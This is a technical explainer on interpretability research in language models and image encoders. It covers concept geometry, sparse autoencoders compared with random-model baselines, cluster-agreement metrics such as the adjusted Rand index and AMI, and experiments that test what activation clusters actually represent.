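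The simplex is weak evidence about learning, because the shape appears for any words. Its size could still be informative. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.1, but if every two of them have a cosine of 0.2, the average has a length of 0.46. The version published in 2025, also titled *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describes categories as polytopes, the broader family of flat-sided shapes that includes simplices, but this wording doesn't make the shape's existence more informative.

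The hierarchy claim has better support. Before training, a token's output vector is random and unrelated to its meaning, so shuffled trained vectors provide much the same baseline as untrained ones. The split-data result is therefore evidence that training arranged the vectors by category. But what the model learned may be fairly simple. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar geometry from how often words appear near one another. It finds this geometry both in language models and in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. The paper concludes that the hierarchical structure is real but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

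The method also covers only concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method can't test whether a model represents Babe Ruth as a baseball player, and studies such cases in the intermediate layers instead.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat each direction, called a feature or latent, as a possible concept, and often use a language model to describe the texts that activate it.

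Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on the models with their initial weights, on the models with matched random weights (with and without trained embeddings), and on a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh noise vector. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated that feature.

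In many settings, the explanations for random models scored about as well as those for trained ones, while the noise control scored near chance. The autoencoder also often rebuilt activations from random and trained models with similar accuracy. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. On several measures, the matched random weights were closer to the trained model than the initial weights were, possibly because the initial weights differ in size.

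When the noise control removes the consistent link between a token and its vector, the scores collapse, which suggests that they depend on this link. A random model keeps the link, so it can have a feature that responds only to the word "court". Such a feature is easy to explain but requires no learning.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in random models most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. The noise control also had a wide spread, so this measure has to be combined with the explanation score. A feature that responds to many different tokens and has an accurate explanation is better evidence of learning than either result alone.

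Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and their study doesn't show this. It used one family of models and one collection of text. They also cite work on chess models in which autoencoders recovered meaningful structure considerably better from trained networks than from random ones. A single token may reveal less about a chess position than about the topic of a text.

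### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their baselines test whether the autoencoder learned meaningful features, not whether the model did. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and built three restricted autoencoders:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change.
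- The frozen encoder has random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The restricted versions scored close to ordinary autoencoders in the paper's main comparison. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could explain the features, and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which changes one fact in the model, such as the country that Paris is in, while trying to leave others unchanged, such as the language people speak there.

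Most of this near-match comes from the soft-frozen version, which can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. In one comparison of reconstruction quality, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.85, the soft-frozen one 0.79, and the two fully frozen ones 0.58 and 0.60. On causal editing, the version with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.63, while ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72 to 0.74. These two tests therefore detect some of what the autoencoder learns.

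Predicting a concept from a single feature is a much weaker test. The frozen decoder and the ordinary autoencoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. With more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data well even when most of its features are wrong.

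### Structure that beat its baseline

Other studies of autoencoder features found structure that random baselines didn't reproduce. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked whether features that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions. They recorded which of about 16,000 features in Gemma-2-2B were active together within 256-token blocks of 50,000 documents. They then grouped the features once by this co-occurrence and once by direction. One co-occurrence group was active mainly on code and mathematics.

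The two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did after the researchers shuffled the labels of one. A linear classifier also predicted a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than it did when random vectors replaced the features. The label shuffle is a fair test here because the co-occurrence groups don't use the directions.

The result is strong evidence of a relationship, but 954 standard deviations doesn't mean the groupings are nearly identical. With 16,000 features in two equal groups, an agreement of only about 0.06 would be that far above chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both baselines also use the trained model. An autoencoder trained on a random model would show how much of the relationship comes from the text and the architecture. Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

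Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for a more specific pattern. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to a text being in the first, second or third person. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every combination is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one possibility. Earlier work had found such shapes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences.

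Levinson grouped 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B by direction, fitted simplices to the activity of each group, and selected 13 clusters for testing. For comparison, Levinson also divided the features into random groups of the same sizes, and three of these null clusters passed the same geometric screening. The main test asked whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Three real clusters passed for points near the corners and four for points in the interior, which makes five different clusters in total. None of the three null clusters passed. (A table caption mentions one that did, but the table's own figures show none.)

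Five successes among 13 real clusters and none among three null clusters is weak evidence of a difference. If the five successes were distributed randomly among the 16 clusters, all three null clusters would fail about 29% of the time. The very small p-values in the paper, some below 10⁻¹⁵, compare predictions for 50 tokens within one cluster and don't measure how often null clusters would pass. The difference is clearer in the screening. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, at least 13 of the 16 would be real only about 1% of the time.

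However, the random groups were a weak baseline at that stage. The algorithm had chosen the real groups because their directions fit into a low-dimensional space, while the random groups were not selected this way. Running the same algorithm on features from an untrained model would be a stricter test, and only that comparison would help show whether training produced the clusters.

Changing the model's activations gave less clear results. Levinson pushed them towards different corners and checked whether the generated text changed as expected. The real clusters scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the null clusters between 0.15 and 0.36. The highest-scoring cluster, which seems to represent grammatical person, had also passed the prediction test, but only near the corners.

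### When the untrained model scores higher

A trained model can have a lower silhouette score than its random copy because it represents more about each input. The untrained network whose topic labels scored 0.12 had squared distances of 0.07 within a topic and 0.09 between topics, so the squared distance between topic centres was 0.02. Suppose training doubles this to 0.04, but also adds 0.40 to every squared distance because the model now represents tone, grammar and likely next words. The squared distances become 0.47 within a topic and 0.51 between topics, and the score falls to 1 − √(0.47/0.51), or about 0.04.

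The topic centres are farther apart than before training, and a linear probe will separate the topics more easily if the added variation lies in other directions.

Labels that stay the same throughout a prompt can make the difference larger. A random network that gives all the tokens of a prompt nearly the same vector will score well on such labels. A trained language model has to predict a different next token at most positions, so it must keep many of those vectors apart. The random network then scores higher because it has lost information.

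If the trained model scores lower than the untrained one, that therefore counts against the claim that training made these groups more compact, but not against the claim that the model learned the category. To test whether it learned the category, the researcher can train the same kind of linear probe on each model and compare the probes' accuracy on new inputs. The untrained model is still needed as a baseline because Alain and Bengio obtained useful probe results from layers with random weights. The comparison is most informative when the words alone don't reveal the label. For example, prompts could use "court" in both its legal and tennis senses but otherwise share their vocabulary, which would give an untrained network little information for telling the two senses apart.

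## How to check what the clusters correspond to

Clusters can score higher than shuffled labels, structureless data and an untrained model and still have the wrong name. All of these tests depend only on where the points lie and how they are grouped. If "deductive problems" and "problems from dataset A" describe the same inputs, they produce the same grouping, and therefore the same silhouette scores, p-values and probe accuracies. To choose between the names, a researcher needs inputs that fit only one of them, or an experiment that changes the representations.

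### Reasoning modes or task format?

Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems for each of three types of reasoning. Deduction applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. Each type came from its own dataset, so the three groups of problems can be named by reasoning type or by dataset.

| Reasoning mode | Dataset | Answer options | Model's accuracy |
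|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive | LogiQA 2.0, logic questions about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Inductive | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abductive | αNLI, choosing what best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

The probe reached its 100% accuracy at layer 32, on problems held out from its training. None of 5,000 label shuffles did as well, so p was below 0.0002. UMAP drew three clean groups, and by a nearest-neighbour measure less than 1.5% of points fell inside another mode's region. The researchers then ran four controls:

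1. They trained a probe to predict the dataset instead of the reasoning mode. It also reached 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels are identical.
2. They tried to predict the mode from the number of answer options alone. Accuracy was 33.3%, the chance level.
3. They left out αNLI, so that every problem had four options. The probe was still almost perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.
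4. They used the dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response to predict each vector, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude from the fourth control that task format explains the entire separation. But the control would give this result even if the model represented reasoning modes. Subtracting what the dataset predicts gives all three datasets nearly the same average vector, so a linear probe can barely separate them. Because each dataset corresponds to one reasoning mode, this also removes any average difference between modes. They acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a version that subtracts only what the number of options and the response length predict.

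In the second control, a classifier given only the number of options had a reported accuracy of 33.3%. It could have reached 67% by identifying every αNLI problem and guessing between the other two datasets, so it probably fitted badly.

The researchers also examined behaviour by comparing the model's written reasoning with a description of each mode and assigning it to the most similar one. The assigned mode matched the intended one 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They interpret this small difference as a sign that the model reasons in largely the same way across problems. However, with several hundred answers, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the reasoning did vary somewhat with the type of problem. The comparison may also miss differences that the descriptions don't mention.

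Finally, they tried steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it generates text. They used the difference between the average vectors of two modes and compared it with 20 random directions of the same size. On problems the model had got wrong before, it answered 40.0% correctly with the targeted direction and 31.7% on average with the random ones (p = 0.286). The test used at most 15 problems, so the difference amounts to little more than one problem, and the test could easily have missed a real effect.

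The study therefore gives good reason not to treat "reasoning mode" as an established name for the three groups. Qwen3-14B may still represent deduction, induction and abduction separately, but the study's design can't distinguish such representations from differences in dataset format.

### Agreement with external labels

The first check on a name is to measure how well the found clusters agree with external labels. The adjusted Rand index does this by counting pairs of points. Suppose K-means divides ten prompts into two clusters:

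| | Law | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A group of n prompts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. Count the pairs that share both a cluster and a topic. The two groups of four contain 6 pairs each, for a total of 12.
2. Count the pairs that share a cluster, which is 10 + 10 = 20, and the pairs that share a topic, which is also 20.
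3. Calculate how many pairs would share both by chance. The ten prompts form 45 pairs, so the expected number is 20 × 20/45 = 8.9.
4. Take the average of the two counts from step 2, which is 20, as the maximum.
5. The index is (12 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9) = 0.28.

Eight of the ten prompts are in the cluster where their topic is most common, but the index is only 0.28 because it corrects for the many matching pairs expected by chance.

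Normalised mutual information measures how much a point's cluster reveals about its label. It uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits:

NMI = MI / mean(H(clusters), H(labels))

Mutual information (MI) is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label. In the example, two equally common topics have an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the cluster reduces this to 0.72 bits, so MI is 0.28 bits. The label and cluster entropies are both 1 bit, so NMI is also 0.28.

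NMI differs from the adjusted Rand index mainly in having no correction for chance, so it can rise simply because there are more clusters. If each of the ten prompts had its own cluster, each cluster would contain only one topic, and NMI would be 0.46 even though nothing had been grouped. The adjusted Rand index would be 0. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting the mutual information expected by chance from both the numerator and denominator, which also gives 0 here.

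Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, studied image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. Some had learned from labelled images and others, called self-supervised, from images without labels. The researchers clustered the vectors for 26 datasets and compared the clusters with the known classes. They used AMI rather than the adjusted Rand index because AMI works better when classes differ greatly in size.

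Agreement also depends on how the researcher treats points that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned. For one encoder's vectors of ImageNet photographs, AMI was 0.64 when the researchers counted the unassigned points as one extra cluster and 0.82 when they left those points out, which limited the score to the points that were easiest to cluster.

A researcher should measure how well the clusters agree with every recorded label, including nuisance variables. On a dataset of breast tumour microscope images, the clusters from DINO, a self-supervised encoder, had an AMI of 0.14 with whether the tumour was malignant, 0.32 with the magnification and 0.36 with the source slide, so it would be a mistake to call them "malignant" and "benign".

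Part of the gap comes from the number of classes. With 32 equally sized clusters, AMI can reach at most about 0.33 for a label with two equally sized classes and 0.57 for one with four, such as magnification. The AMI for magnification is still closer to its limit than the AMI for malignancy. Lowe and colleagues also define a version of AMI that divides by the entropy of the labels alone, which removes most of the effect of the number of classes.

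High agreement with a label doesn't show that the clusters correspond to it if another label divides the data the same way. When each reasoning mode has its own dataset, clusters that matched the modes perfectly would have an adjusted Rand index of 1 with both the mode and the dataset.

### New inputs that separate the two explanations

The second check uses new prompts that vary the nuisance variable while holding the supposed category fixed. *LASA* has such inputs because it compares translations of the same query.

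In the image study, new inputs were needed because photographs of birds often have similar backgrounds, so a cluster called "birds" might depend partly on sky and branches. Lowe and colleagues used versions of 4,050 photographs with the main object pasted onto another photograph's background. The table gives the AMI between clusters and object classes for four encoders with the same architecture, averaged over six ways of running the clustering algorithms.

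| Encoder | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| MoCo-v3 (self-supervised) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| VICReg (self-supervised) | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The four encoders show almost the same agreement on the original photographs. But with random backgrounds, agreement is 0.20 lower for VICReg than for the supervised encoder, so "object class" is a less accurate name for VICReg's clusters. Pasting an object onto any new background also makes the picture look unnatural, and the middle column controls for this. Between that column and the last one, agreement fell by 0.11 for the supervised encoder and 0.18 for VICReg.

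For the reasoning modes, a suitable experiment would be:

1. Write deductive, inductive and abductive problems in each of the three dataset formats, which makes nine combinations.
2. Keep the clusters or the probe from the original problems, without refitting them.
3. Assign each new problem to the nearest existing cluster, or let the probe classify it.
4. Count how often the result matches the reasoning mode and how often it matches the format.

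If a deductive problem rewritten in αNLI's format clusters with the abductive problems, the clusters follow format. If it still clusters with the other deductive problems, format doesn't explain the clusters, though vocabulary or subject matter still could. The researcher needs to vary each suspected nuisance variable separately. The researcher should also reword some problems without changing their format, because rewording alone can move a vector. Goudarzi and colleagues included such rewordings in their prompting test.

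Sahoo and colleagues recommend building benchmarks in which all reasoning modes share the same format, number of options and vocabulary. They also suggest looking for types of reasoning within a single dataset, where the format is already the same.

### Naming clusters against decoys

People or language models that name clusters can find a common theme in almost any set of texts. So the third check is whether they can tell a real cluster from a decoy, a set of texts drawn from different clusters.

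A 2026 experiment clustered activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its 50,000 documents gave nearly 25 million token vectors. K-means first sorted a sample of one million vectors into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. Some of the first 64 clusters appeared to contain mostly verbs, place names or biomedical terms. Some later splits were hard to interpret. For example, when k-means divided the verb cluster, "is", "was" and "are" appeared in both parts.

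In each of 500 trials, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash received two sets of 20 short passages, with one token marked in each passage. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one passage from each of 20 other clusters. The model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same test with features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right about 79% of the time.

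This is strong evidence that the passages closest to a cluster's centre share something recognisable. Like the judge test by Goudarzi and colleagues, it doesn't show that there are gaps between the clusters. It also doesn't show that training produced the clusters, because many of them depend heavily on the marked token and the experiment had no untrained-model baseline.

The passages were also far from typical of their clusters. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate passages, and the judge saw only the 20 closest to the centre, roughly the top 0.01%. An autoencoder feature had about 39 candidates on average, so the judge saw about half of them. This difference could explain why the clusters did better than the autoencoder.

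Most importantly, the test doesn't check the name. A judge could easily tell twenty LogiQA questions from a mixture of other texts by recognising either deduction or just the layout. In a better test, the judge is given the proposed name and has to pick out members of the cluster from similar passages that don't belong. Those passages should share the feature that is the obvious alternative explanation for the cluster. The Qwen2.5 experiment found several clusters for the word "in", including one for "in" after a verb and one for "in" in medical texts. A test of the name "medical 'in'" should use only passages that contain "in", and some of the medical passages should come from other clusters. The test should also include passages from the edge of the cluster, not just its centre.

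### Changing the representations

Even a correctly named cluster may have no effect on what the model does. The fourth check is to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the cluster's name. A model may use the information in a cluster without using the gaps between clusters, so this check gives more direct evidence about the model's use of the information than of the grouping.

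In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the researcher replaced the vector of a prompt's last token with one pointing towards a cluster's centre, at the original distance from the overall average. One prompt ended with "import java", the start of a Java import statement. Without the replacement, the model continued with a package from the "java" family. When the new vector pointed towards the centre of a cluster of "org" tokens, the model continued as though the prompt had ended in "org". In another example, pointing the vector towards the centre of a cluster of full stops made the model start a new sentence in the middle of an old one.

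The model clearly uses what these vectors represent. But an average of any large set of "org" vectors would probably have the same effect, even if they formed no distinct cluster. The report of the experiment describes two examples and gives no success rate or comparison with random vectors, so we can't tell how often the method works.

Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, tested an intervention on a larger scale. They gave five language models multiple-choice questions and recorded the vector of the last token before the answer. In each model, the vectors changed abruptly between two neighbouring layers and began to form clusters by answer letter. The researchers used 4,000 questions to find the ten directions with the most variance, removed these directions from the vectors at one layer, and measured accuracy on 1,000 other questions.

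Removing the ten directions just after the change broke up the clusters and reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Removing ten directions at any of the three preceding layers had little effect, so the number removed doesn't by itself explain the damage. However, the directions after the change probably contain much of the information about the answer. A stricter control would remove directions with the same amount of variance but no relation to the answer letters.

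Qwen3-8B was the exception. It lost its clusters at that layer but formed them again later, and its accuracy fell only a little. The clusters at that layer were therefore not essential to its answers, and enough information must have remained elsewhere in the model to rebuild them.

The labels were the letters A to D, so these clusters could represent the letter the model is about to write rather than the content of the answer. A researcher could test this by reordering the options so that the same answer has a different letter. If the vector moves to the new letter's cluster, "answer letter" is the better name for these clusters.

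### How well silhouette scores predict these results

Coskun and colleagues also measured silhouette scores before and after the change. The table gives the results for one set of science questions. The silhouette scores use the correct answer letters as labels, and the adjusted Rand index compares those letters with four K-means clusters. Early decoding is the model's accuracy when it answers directly from that layer, and guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.25.

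| Model | Silhouette: before → after | Adjusted Rand index: before → after | Early decoding: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | -0.02 → 0.23 | 0.19 → 0.78 | 0.26 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 → 0.27 | 0.16 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.11 | 0.25 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.01 → 0.07 | 0.08 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.78 |

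All three measures rose in every model. After the change, the silhouette score and the adjusted Rand index ranked the five models in the same order. Early decoding gave a different order, with Qwen2.5-3B having the second-highest silhouette score but the lowest decoding accuracy. The researchers chose the two layers partly because clustering changed sharply between them, so joint rises of this size are not typical of neighbouring layers.

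K-means recovers the answer letters well in most of the models. A reader relying on the usual cut-offs would miss this, because four of the five models have silhouette scores below 0.25 even after the change, which would count as "no substantial structure".

Image encoders show the opposite problem, where clusters that don't match the labels can still get ordinary silhouette scores. *Zero-shot Clustering of Embeddings with Self-Supervised Learnt Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the image study, gives scores for ten datasets. The table shows eight of those datasets for a supervised encoder and K-means. The silhouette scores were calculated after UMAP had reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions.

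| Images | Silhouette score | AMI with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Flowers | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Everyday objects, 100 classes | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Bird species | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Street numbers | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Aircraft models | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Plant and animal species | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The clusters of bird pictures and street-number pictures have the same silhouette score, but agreement with the labels is about eight times as high for the birds. The label for a street number is the digit in the centre of the picture. The researchers looked at the clusters and found that they corresponded more to the colour and font of the digits. The clusters may still be good groups of similar pictures, but it would be wrong to describe them as grouped by digit.

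Across all ten datasets, silhouette scores and AMI had a correlation of 0.65 for one encoder architecture and 0.70 for the other. The correlation within individual datasets varied widely. It was 0.95 for handwritten digits, about 0.3 for aircraft and about -0.1 for street numbers, so on street numbers the silhouette score was no guide to which encoder's clusters best matched the digits.

The 2024 version covered more datasets and again found a strong correlation, which was higher in UMAP space than in the original space. UMAP can still exaggerate separation, because an inflated score can rank clusterings usefully. Lowe and colleagues recommend the score as a substitute for agreement when labels are unavailable, but advise checking it against a smaller labelled sample. They also found that it doesn't work well for untrained networks.

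The silhouette score is useful for deciding which clusterings to examine first if they come from the same or similar inputs, were processed the same way, and have similar numbers of clusters. Higher scores should also go with better agreement with labels on a sample of the inputs. For example, a researcher with 200 candidate clusterings could label a few hundred inputs, calculate the adjusted Rand index between those labels and 20 of the clusterings, and use the silhouette score to rank the other 180 only if the two measures correlate positively.

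*Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) also makes limited use of the score. It clusters the vectors that language models store for their tokens and reports silhouette scores between 0.003 and 0.075. It uses these scores to compare sources of vectors at a fixed number of clusters, and says it does not treat them as evidence that the clusters are well separated. Since the vectors from each source lie in a different space, even this comparison needs support from another measure.
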